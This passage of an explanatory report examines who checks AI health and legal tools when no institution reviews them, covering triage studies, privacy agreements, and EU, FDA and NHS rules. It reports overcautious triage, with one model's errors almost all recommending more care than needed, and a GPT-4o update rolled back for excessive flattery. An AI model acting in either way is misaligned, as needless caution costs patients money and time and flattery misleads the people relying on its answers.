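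The gap between 95% and 35% does not measure the harm from using a chatbot without a doctor, because the models working alone received a complete scenario written by a doctor, which real patients cannot supply. For a person at home, a search engine is a better comparison, and the difference there was small. The participants were also not ill. They might have tried harder if the headache had been their own, but a real patient may not notice all the symptoms that the scenario listed.

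The trial used models from late 2024, and newer ones give better answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access. Other physicians rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above the physician-written ones. The model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for the context it needed. But the raters judged written answers, so the comparison does not show whether ordinary users would volunteer the important facts or follow the advice. Science News reported that participants in the Oxford trial sometimes ignored a chatbot's correct diagnosis.

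### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reported test of a consumer health product. It covered triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health from January 9 to 11, 2026, within days of its launch. According to their log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, such as changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. The product had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

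ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 33 of 64 answers about the emergencies, or 51.6%. Those 64 answers covered only two scenarios. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the errors and diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the product recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Including those answers lowers the error rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often real users get dangerous advice, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

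The test also showed that examination and laboratory results can make the product's answers more accurate. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health got 5% of its answers right when given only symptoms and medical history, and 66% when also given vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Every wrong answer in these cases recommended more care than the patient needed, because staying at home was the lowest level of care it could recommend. In the two emergencies, the extra information did not help overall. ChatGPT Health treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

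A professional also has to resist reassurance from people around the patient. In borderline cases, the AI's advice shifted in 13% of answers when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when they did not. Hua and colleagues note that most of these shifts were towards less urgent care.

Some failures concerned suicide. When one patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, the product displayed its crisis banner in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, though those results should not affect whether a suicidal person sees a crisis line. The triage advice was better. In psychiatric cases with a single correct triage level, only one of 64 answers was too low.

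Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia repeated the triage test with six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original 60 cases but changed how the models had to answer (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). The table covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

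| Model and form of the test | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 variations, letter answer | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, basic variation only, letter answer | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six other models, original wording, letter answer | 17% |
| Six other models, patient's wording, free answer | 50% |
| Six other models, patient's wording, letter answer | 21% |

Every answer counted as an error in the 50% figure still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many recommended going the same day. The ketoacidosis patient was typically advised to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high. A clinician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe, and did not share the original researchers' view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

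Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a single-message test cannot measure triage, because the model never receives the patient's reply. About 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. This makes the original headline figure unreliable, but it also leaves the patient responsible for an important step. A nurse on a telephone line can wait while someone finds a glucose meter, and call back if the line goes dead, but a chatbot that has given sensible conditional advice usually cannot check whether the patient followed it.

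Newer models do not necessarily triage better. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases based on real people's questions in an online community. The older model o1-mini was the most accurate, at 74%. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2, one of the newest tested, made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them recommended too much care. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the results are weak evidence of how often models miss them.

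Users also cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to warn them when an answer is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers that underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot rated its confidence as high in all 23.

OpenAI responded to the ChatGPT Health study by saying that access to the product was limited and that it was still improving safety before a broader release, Medical Economics reported. It opened the product to all US adults about six months after the test. Independent evidence from real patients remains thin. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found only four eligible studies, all of which tested tools with fixed rules rather than language models.

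### 23andMe and BetterHelp

Two earlier consumer products show how long a fault can last when no institution reviews a product first. 23andMe, founded in 2006, sold genetic tests that customers took at home by spitting into a tube. By November 2013 its website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions, according to the *Warning Letter* in which the FDA told the company it was selling a medical device without authorisation.

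The FDA objected that 23andMe had not shown its results were right, either analytically (whether the test reads the DNA correctly) or clinically (whether the DNA predicts the disease). The agency had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company and exchanged hundreds of emails, according to Medical Xpress (2013). It was particularly worried about the report on BRCA genes, some variants of which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false alarm could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false all-clear could leave a real risk unnoticed, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA tells 23andMe to stop, get clearance*. 23andMe (2013) acknowledged that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication.

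The warning came seven years after the company was founded and more than three years after the US Government Accountability Office reported on misleading results from consumer genetic tests. A hospital laboratory considering the test could have asked for the same validation data before the first patient used it, though the history of Epic's sepsis model shows that not every hospital would have.

In March 2018 the FDA authorised a narrower BRCA report. 23andMe had provided data showing that its test accurately identified three variants in saliva, according to KQED. But scientists knew of more than 1,000 BRCA mutations, and the FDA warned that a negative result did not rule out a dangerous mutation (Diagnostics World, *FDA Authorizes 23andMe BRCA Test For Consumer Use*, 2018). The test was reasonably useful for women with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, among whom the three variants are more common,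 and much less useful for others.

Regulation had therefore addressed the test's accuracy but could not ensure that customers understood the result. A genetic counsellor would ask a customer about her ancestry and her relatives' cancers before telling her what a negative result meant. A customer who reads the report without a counsellor has to know for herself that these questions matter.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, promised to keep users' health information private. According to the FTC, it instead gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies users' email addresses and information from their health questionnaires for advertising. It also displayed a seal that implied HIPAA compliance, although no government agency had checked this. Journalists reported on the data sharing in February 2020, and the FTC announced a $7.8 million settlement three years later, in March 2023. BetterHelp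 did not admit wrongdoing.

BetterHelp connected its users with licensed therapists, but even a therapist who treats a patient well can't see what the company's marketing staff send to Facebook. Someone would have to examine the data leaving the app, which a hospital's security team might do but an individual patient almost never can. Licensed professionals and institutions therefore protect people from different faults, and a consumer AI product can bypass both.

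### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, have never had an institutional reviewer. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022 and let users talk at length with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

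Much of the evidence about possible harm came from parents who read their children's messages afterwards, and the most important restriction on minors arrived more than three years after launch. The lawsuits do not show how often such products harm children or how many lonely teenagers find them helpful. A school counsellor who hears a pupil talk about suicide is expected to involve other adults. A companion chatbot can display a crisis line, but adults may never know about the conversation unless the developer has built a way to alert someone.

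### The case for direct access

People often turn to a chatbot when a professional is not available. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. No health system could see even a small share of them in person, and many of their questions, such as what a term in a test result means, do not need a doctor.

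For someone who has no doctor, or who would wait weeks for an appointment, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative or nothing, so a chatbot should be compared with those, not with a careful physician. The Oxford trial is the best evidence on that comparison, and it found no advantage for the chatbots of 2024. The Fitbit study suggests that a chatbot designed to interview its users could do better. If so, restricting consumers to products that hospitals have approved would do the most harm to people without access to a hospital.

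Excessive caution also harms these people more. A well-insured patient who gets unnecessary advice to see a doctor may lose an afternoon, while an uninsured patient may pay for an emergency visit they did not need, or learn to ignore the advice. A chatbot that nearly always recommends medical care protects its developer from blame for a missed emergency, but gives little help to someone deciding whether a visit is worth the money.

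Consumer access can also help people who do have doctors. Kravitz and colleagues found that doctors gave much better care for major depression when the patient raised the subject of medication. A chatbot could help a patient raise it and could explain the doctor's answer afterwards, so the patient would benefit from direct access while still seeing a doctor.

Some people don't want an institution involved. A nurse who drinks too much may not want to ask the hospital that employs her for help, particularly if it also holds her medical records. A pupil may have a question about sex or an eating disorder that they would never type into a school account. If the hospital or school had to approve the product and could see how people used it, these users might not ask at all. A consumer account keeps the question from the employer or school, though the user then has to trust the company that receives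 it, as BetterHelp's customers did.

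## Which checks developers and individual professionals can take over

When no hospital or law firm reviews an AI tool, the developer and the professional using it can still check it. The developer can test the tool once and fix it for everyone, and the professional knows the patient or client. Neither is well placed to compare the tool's answers with outcomes across a hospital's patients.

### Checks a developer can run for every user

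| Check | What a developer can do for everyone at once | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Have doctors from many specialties rate thousands of answers | Local patients and routines |
| Identity | Confirm a licence | Whether the employer permits the tool |
| Data protection | Exclude conversations from training by default | A doctor's unlocked phone |
| Logs | Record every question and answer | What the doctor did next |
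| Incident reports | Notice the same error in ten cities | Whether the patient came to harm |
| Notice of changes | Tell all users on the same day | Which local procedures relied on the old version |
| Withdrawal | Restore an older version everywhere | Which patients the faulty version affected |

The developer's main advantage is scale. By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. At five minutes each, that would take one person working full time about 30 years. The company's network has more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 specialties, while a rural hospital may have no specialist in most of those fields. Doctors there benefit when the developer corrects an error that a cardiologist elsewhere noticed.

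A developer can also see patterns that no single user can. Suppose 100,000 clinicians each ask ten questions a week and one answer in 250 is faulty. Each clinician gets a faulty answer about once every 25 weeks and may dismiss it. The developer's logs collect 4,000 faulty answers a week, but the developer needs a way to recognise them.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to flag possible factual problems in ordinary ChatGPT's health answers. In June, it reported that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share itself. A 71% fall would leave 2.9% of answers flagged if the share started at 10%, or 0.29% if it started at 1%. These figures also exclude any errors the monitors miss. Still, hardly any hospital could measure a change like this in two months, and the developer can act on it for every user.

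Incident reports are harder to centralise. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of the contract for clinicians who sign a BAA, forbids them to include patient information in support requests, even in a screenshot. This protects privacy, but a wrong answer about a drug dose may be impossible to understand without the patient's age, weight and kidney function. Doctors have to remove identifying details before reporting an error, and busy ones may not bother. A hospital's investigators can open the patient's record and find out what happened.

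The same guide makes the customer responsible for monitoring how people use the product and for securing the devices they use. In a hospital, the IT department can do this. A doctor with an individual account is both the customer and the only user, so doctors have to monitor themselves. OpenAI can supply safe defaults, and it presets or limits some features on accounts with a BAA. But the app may store unfinished messages on a phone, and OpenAI leaves it to the phone's owner to encrypt it.

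Developers need to tell users when a product's tools or instructions change, as well as when its model does. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's published set of clinical test cases, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without the product's added tools and instructions, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). A change to the search tool could alter the answers as much as a change of model. A developer can rerun its old test questions after every update and send physicians only the answers that changed, which would cost far less than having thousands of hospitals each repeat a review. Without this notice, a doctor who has learned one version's weaknesses may trust the next version where it is unreliable.

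A developer can withdraw a faulty version faster than a committee can. In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. Unlike a hospital committee, OpenAI had a commercial interest in approving the update.

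### What OpenAI's pre-launch test measured

The most prominent evidence for developer testing comes from OpenAI's post *Making ChatGPT better for clinicians*. Before the launch, "physician advisors tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work" (quoted in TechTarget), and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The conversations covered clinical care, documentation and research.

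The test measured doctors' opinions of the answers, which are useful because the questions came from real work and an experienced doctor will notice many mistakes. It did not measure whether doctors followed the answers or whether patients did better. It also had no published comparison, so readers can't tell whether doctors would rate a colleague's advice safe and accurate more or less often than the tool's 99.6%.

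The remaining 0.4% is about 28 responses, if the physicians rated one per conversation. At the same rate, a million responses would include 4,000 that a physician would not call safe and accurate. Even if the conversations were a random sample of later use, the true number could plausibly be from about 2,800 to 5,800 per million because of chance alone.

Several things could push the real rate higher:

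- Raters may miss errors. If they notice only half of the faulty responses, the true number is 8,000 per million.
- The failures may cluster. If a third of the conversations concerned patient care and all the failures were among them, the rate for patient care would be 1.2%, or 12,000 per million.
- The advisers may have asked about subjects they knew well, while many of the questions doctors put to OpenEvidence fell outside their own field.

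The real rate could also be lower. OpenAI has released newer models since the test, and some of the 28 responses may have contained only small, harmless inaccuracies. A doctor who already knows the answer will ignore a wrong one. So 4,000 is a reasonable starting point for thinking about scale, but not a forecast of how many patients will be harmed.

In a separate check of 355 examples, three physicians chose the sources that a good answer should cite, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited them more often than human physicians did, Fierce Healthcare reports. Good citations make an answer easier to verify, but the answer can still describe its sources incorrectly, as happened with the law firms that misquoted real cases.

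The same product did much less well on HealthBench Professional, scoring 59.0. That does not mean that 41% of its answers in daily use are wrong. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system tested on it. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who were deliberately trying to find weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they occurred. Graders also use detailed lists of what a good answer should contain, so an answer can lose points for leaving something out without being dangerous.

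Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on the same tasks. Part of that gap may reflect how people write, since a doctor's short answer may be correct but miss several items on the list. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that an unaided doctor is always the safer source.

OpenAI designed both tests, recruited physicians for them and profits from good results. *MDIA* warns of this conflict of interest and treats such benchmarks as technical evidence that cannot replace clinical trials. OpenAI made HealthBench Professional public, so anyone can run another model on it and dispute the grading. But outsiders cannot re-rate the 6,924 conversations in the other test without access to them. OpenAI could remove patients' details from a sample, give it to doctors it does not pay, and agree to let them publish whatever they find.

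Independence would not ensure that answers fit local conditions. Physicians in another OpenAI comparison found that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers failed to adapt to local health care less often than answers written by physicians. But a model can adapt its answers only to the information it has, and it usually has none about a particular hospital's supplies or staff.

### Who can sign an individual BAA

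The business associate agreement (BAA) is the check in an individual clinician's account that looks most like a hospital's. Once a doctor signs it, OpenAI has legal duties to protect the patient data it receives. Whether the contract covers a particular patient depends on who is responsible for that patient's data.

HIPAA's privacy rules bind "covered entities", which include health care providers who send health information electronically in certain transactions, such as insurance claims (eCFR, *§ 160.103 Definitions*). Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) explains that covered entities need a business associate agreement with the vendor even when they share the data for treatment. A doctor who owns a practice can normally sign this agreement on its behalf. An employed doctor normally belongs to the hospital's workforce, which means the employees, trainees, volunteers and others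 whose work it directly controls (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Regulations*). The hospital has to obtain the agreement for its own patients' data, so an employed doctor's signature is enough only if the hospital has authorized the doctor to sign.

The table applies these rules to common cases.

| Clinician | Patients whose data an individual BAA can cover |
|---|---|
| Owner of a solo practice | The practice's patients |
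| Partner in a small practice | The practice's patients, if the partners authorise it |
| Employed hospital doctor | None of the hospital's patients without its authority |
| Hospital doctor who also has a private practice | The private patients only |
| Contractor at a hospital | Depends on the contractor's agreement with the hospital |

Being a covered entity under HIPAA would not entitle an employed doctor to give away the hospital's records. A doctor who sends no electronic claims can still be a covered entity, because the US health department has said that a provider becomes one when a hospital sends claims electronically on the provider's behalf, according to Bricker Graydon. OpenAI's guide requires the customer to have permission from every HIPAA-regulated organisation whose data is involved, so the doctor would still need the hospital's permission.

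MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns clinicians that the business associate agreement (BAA) they can accept individually with OpenEvidence does not cover MaineHealth's data. The health system had tried to negotiate its own agreement with the company but could not get acceptable terms.

MaineHealth still let staff use OpenEvidence as long as they left out patient data. UCI Health, a university health system in California, prohibited staff from asking clinical questions of ChatGPT, OpenEvidence and DoxGPT, a similar tool for doctors, even without patient data. It told staff that "HIPAA compliant" does not mean approved. The same question to OpenEvidence could therefore be allowed at MaineHealth and prohibited at UCI Health, and checking the doctor's licence would not show which policy applied.

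If a hospital doctor signs anyway, the hospital may never learn that the account exists. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare contract, which may differ from the one clinicians now sign, requires the company to report data breaches to its customer, who under an individual BAA is the doctor. The hospital must by law tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, but it may not be able to do so unless the doctor passes on the company's report.

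The hospital also never learns which patients' details the doctor entered or which answers were wrong. When a doctor changes jobs, the hospital can close their email account but not their personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's guide requires customers to delete an organisation's patient data once they no longer have permission to use it. Only the departing doctor can delete that data, and the hospital cannot confirm that they have.

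The hospital may still have to pay the penalty. When the health department wrote the original privacy rule, it said it would fine the covered entity rather than members of its workforce, according to Bricker Graydon. Holland & Hart adds that knowing misuse of patient data can bring criminal penalties. Doctors may also have broken their contract with OpenAI, since the 2024 version requires customers to guarantee that they have obtained any permissions they need.

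That version also requires customers to test the service for accuracy in their own use cases before they rely on it for health care. A large hospital could assign this local validation to its data scientists, but a family doctor who signs the same clause, which few people will read, takes on the same duty. If the 2024 limit on liability applies to a free account, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million under the healthcare contract, because the alternative limit, three times what the customer paid, would be zero.

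The individual BAA works best for people who never had an institution to review anything, such as doctors in solo practice. It is an improvement for them because it provides privacy terms that they could hardly have negotiated themselves. OpenAI does not offer a BAA for ChatGPT Business, its ordinary plan for companies, and signs one for ChatGPT Enterprise only if the customer has a sales-managed account.

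OpenAI could reduce the problem by asking clinicians where they work and letting hospitals register a refusal, so that a doctor at UCI Health would see the hospital's policy before signing. It already leaves a riskier step to hospitals. A hospital administrator must set up its plugin for Epic, the records system, and OpenAI does not offer the plugin to individual clinicians' accounts. A hospital can also monitor use itself, as UCI Health planned to do with a warning page that would record which staff continued to an outside AI site. The hospital would then know which staff use these tools on its computers, but not what they ask or what they do on their phones.

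### Professional rules and malpractice insurance

Developers expect professionals to check what the software produces. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT for Clinicians nevertheless helps doctors work through possible diagnoses, and its help page leaves every care decision to them. OpenAI's general terms forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for developers to shift liability to users.

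Professional bodies largely agree that the user is responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the care they give and must apply their own judgment to its output. State boards do not test the tools. They can discipline doctors who fail to use that judgment, but they usually act only after a complaint.

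The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from 2024, is more practical and applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers have to understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

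One of the opinion's examples amounts to local validation by a single person. A lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts can first test it on a smaller set that the lawyer also reads. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every remaining contract. A solo lawyer can run this test in an afternoon. But even if the AI summarises 60 contracts without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 50 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000.

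The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules. It also can't ensure that anyone follows its advice. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers filed invented citations even though the firm had a stricter verification rule.

Malpractice insurers have a financial reason to care whether professionals check AI's work. They also see claims from thousands of practices, so they could notice when one tool keeps appearing. An insurer could ask at renewal which AI tools a practice uses and charge less if the practice tests them. But malpractice claims can take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

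Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI. It would apply to several kinds of liability policy, including some that cover professional errors. Such an exclusion protects patients only if it makes the professional more careful. If the professional never reads it, there may be less money to compensate an injured patient. Many employed doctors depend on their hospital's insurance and should check whether it covers work with a tool the hospital has banned.

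### Whether professionals catch AI errors

Rules that make professionals responsible for AI errors help only if the professionals can spot those errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted mistakes in part of the advice that some doctors received. Those doctors made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who received correct advice, although all of them had taken a course that covered how to judge AI output critically. The trial was small and used written cases, so the size of the effect could be quite different on a ward. The result does not depend much on how good the model was, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

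A 2025 trial with law students, by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, suggests the choice of tool also matters. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, handed in more invented material than students who worked without AI. Students who used a legal product that looked up real sources handed in about as little as those without AI. The participants were students and o1-preview is long out of date, but the comparison favours products that make checking easier over products that merely tell users to check.

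Better tools can make human checking harder to sustain because faulty answers become rarer. If a doctor spends five minutes verifying each answer and one in 250 is faulty, the doctor will spend about 21 hours checking for each faulty answer, and may still miss it. Few people will keep that up, and it would be a poor use of a doctor's time when the question is how to word a referral letter. It makes more sense to verify every answer that could lead to a dangerous dose or a missed emergency and to skim the rest.

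The developer's check and the doctor's may also miss the same errors, so multiplying the share each misses can understate how many get past both. OpenAI's advisers were doctors, and the company can correct the kinds of errors they notice before launch. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that look right to a doctor. If 4,000 faulty answers remained and doctors caught three-quarters of them, 1,000 would get through, but doctors may catch far fewer than three-quarters. A second check adds most when it uses different information, such as a pharmacist's record of the patient's other drugs or the full text of a cited case.

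Doctors who work alone also rarely find out which errors they missed. At Penda Health in Nairobi, colleagues gave clinicians that feedback. A developer could provide part of it by giving doctors practice cases with planted errors and then showing them what they overlooked. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The practice cases would have to stay clearly separate from real patients, and they would teach doctors to recognise only the kinds of mistake the developer already knows about.

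## Which checks regulators, certifiers and courts can take over

Developers and individual professionals can't do all the checks that a hospital or school district does. Lawmakers could assign some of the rest to regulators, certifiers or courts, but several laws assign them to the organisation that uses the product. When a doctor or patient starts using a product alone, that organisation may not know it has a duty, or there may be no organisation involved.

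### Laws that depend on a deployer

The EU AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that finds a serious risk must stop using the system and tell the developer and the authorities. A hospital that did all this would cover about half of the ten functions of institutional review.

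None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules now start in 2027 or 2028, depending on the system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For a list of sensitive uses, they start on December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The list includes education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and also the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028.

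The Act's definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a doctor who runs a practice alone is a deployer. If an employed doctor uses a private account without the hospital's knowledge, it is less clear whether the deployer is the doctor or the hospital. A patient at home is not a deployer. Few people would want to fine a patient for failing to keep logs, but the Act does not assign a deployer's duties to anybody else when a patient uses the system.

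Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer states. But under Article 25, a user who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. A teacher who marks essays with a general chatbot might therefore have to produce technical documentation that no teacher could write. A regulator seems unlikely to enforce this against one teacher.

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the work more explicitly, with one safety standard for the makers of health software and another for the organisations that use it. Under DCB0129, the maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 gives similar duties to the hospital, general practice or care provider that uses the software. If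 a tool drafts hospital discharge letters, the maker may record the risk that a draft omits a drug, but only the hospital can decide which staff member will compare each letter with the prescription chart.

Health bodies must "have regard to" the current NHS Digital clinical risk management standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* implies when it describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and in February 2026 extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England is reviewing the standards and expects to use these powers when it revises them.

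NHS England held 11 focus groups for the review in 2025. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified important gaps, including in AI governance. Participants also said that nobody checked compliance well enough. NHS England has meanwhile cut a quarter of the questions from its separate assessment form for digital products, mainly to remove duplication.

| Who uses the product | EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | England's DCB0160 |
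|---|---|---|
| A hospital that adopts it | The hospital has the duties | The hospital assesses the risks |
| A doctor who owns a practice | The doctor or the practice has them | The practice assesses the risks |
| An employed doctor with a private account | Unclear | The hospital is responsible but may not know |
| A patient at home | Nobody has them | Nobody assesses the risks |

Direct release can also weaken the part of the English system that applies to developers. NHS England tells developers to meet the standards if they want the NHS to adopt their technology, but a developer that signs up doctors and patients individually can operate without NHS adoption.

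### How the FDA classifies medical chatbots

The FDA regulates medical devices whether or not a hospital buys them, but a chatbot's developer can often argue that its product is not a device. Congress exempted several kinds of software from the definition in 2016 (DLA Piper, *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances*, 2026). On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two of them, decision support for clinicians and low-risk wellness products.

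Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the head of the FDA presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions it. They add that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that a day later the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

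Decision support software has to pass four tests to be exempt.

| Test | Chatbot for doctors | Chatbot for patients |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Passes on text, fails if it interprets a scan or heart trace | Same |
| It works with medical information, such as records or guidelines | Passes | Passes |
| It supports a health care professional | Passes | Fails |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Depends on the answer and the time available | Fails, as there is no professional |

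A chatbot for doctors has a reasonable case for exemption from device rules. Checking users' licences helps it meet the third test, and linking to published guidelines helps it meet the fourth. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided only one option is clinically appropriate.

The fourth test is harder to pass in an emergency, because the doctor has no time to read the sources. A chatbot might be exempt when a doctor uses it to choose a blood pressure drug but not when the patient is having a stroke. The developer cannot know in advance what doctors will ask, though it can make the chatbot refuse some kinds of question or state that the product is not for emergencies. The exemption also assumes that doctors will notice bad advice if they can see the reasons for it. Doctors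 in the Pakistani trial often missed the mistakes that researchers had planted.

A chatbot for patients fails the third test, so its developer needs another argument. One is that the product is for general wellness, which covers things like sleep, fitness and diet. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies taking this route to keep specific diseases out of their claims, labels and marketing. A chatbot that suggests an earlier bedtime fits this category easily, but one that tells a user their chest pain is probably heartburn does not.

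Developers can also point to a disclaimer like OpenAI's and argue that they never intended the product for medical use. The disclaimer supports that argument, but a company's marketing can still bring its software under FDA oversight, as AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* points out. If the FDA accepts the argument, the patient's version reaches the public without FDA review, even though it lacks the professional whose involvement justifies exempting the doctor's version.

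### US transparency rules for AI in health records

Hospitals are about to lose a federal rule that has helped them review AI. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. When HHS (2023) announced the rule, it said that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of US hospitals used certified software.

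On October 26, 2026, the federal health IT office, ONC, finalised *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule that removes this requirement. Most of the rule takes effect at the end of December, 60 days after publication. It removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and changes seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor their predictive tools for declining performance, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

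ONC argued that clinicians rarely read the disclosures, which is probably true, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospitals' own governance, purchasing and safety teams. Those teams could compare what a developer promised with what the tool later did.

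Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts and again whenever a model changes. A system with 30 hospitals can insist on this, but a rural hospital with one possible supplier probably can't. Independent hospitals were already the least likely to test their tools.

The rule applied to tools that came with certified record software, so it never covered a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. Removing the rule does not change what those doctors know about their chatbots, but it makes institutional review less useful, because a committee will have less information before it decides.

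As paying customers, governments can still obtain facts about AI. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI-assisted coverage decisions in six states. In the first three months, its managers sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total reached 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This is not an error rate, because the software may have been right to pass some of those requests to a human. The public learned of these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

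### Germany's register of health apps

Germany has gone further than most countries in making app developers prove that their products help patients. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe digital health applications (DiGA) from an official register, and public health insurers must pay for them. The federal medicines and devices institute, BfArM, checks each app's safety, data protection and evidence. The developer must show a "positive care effect", which means either better health or a practical improvement, such as helping patients follow their treatment.

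A developer without enough evidence can apply for a provisional place. The developer then has 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension, to run a study comparing patients who use the app with those who do not. Insurers also pay during this period.

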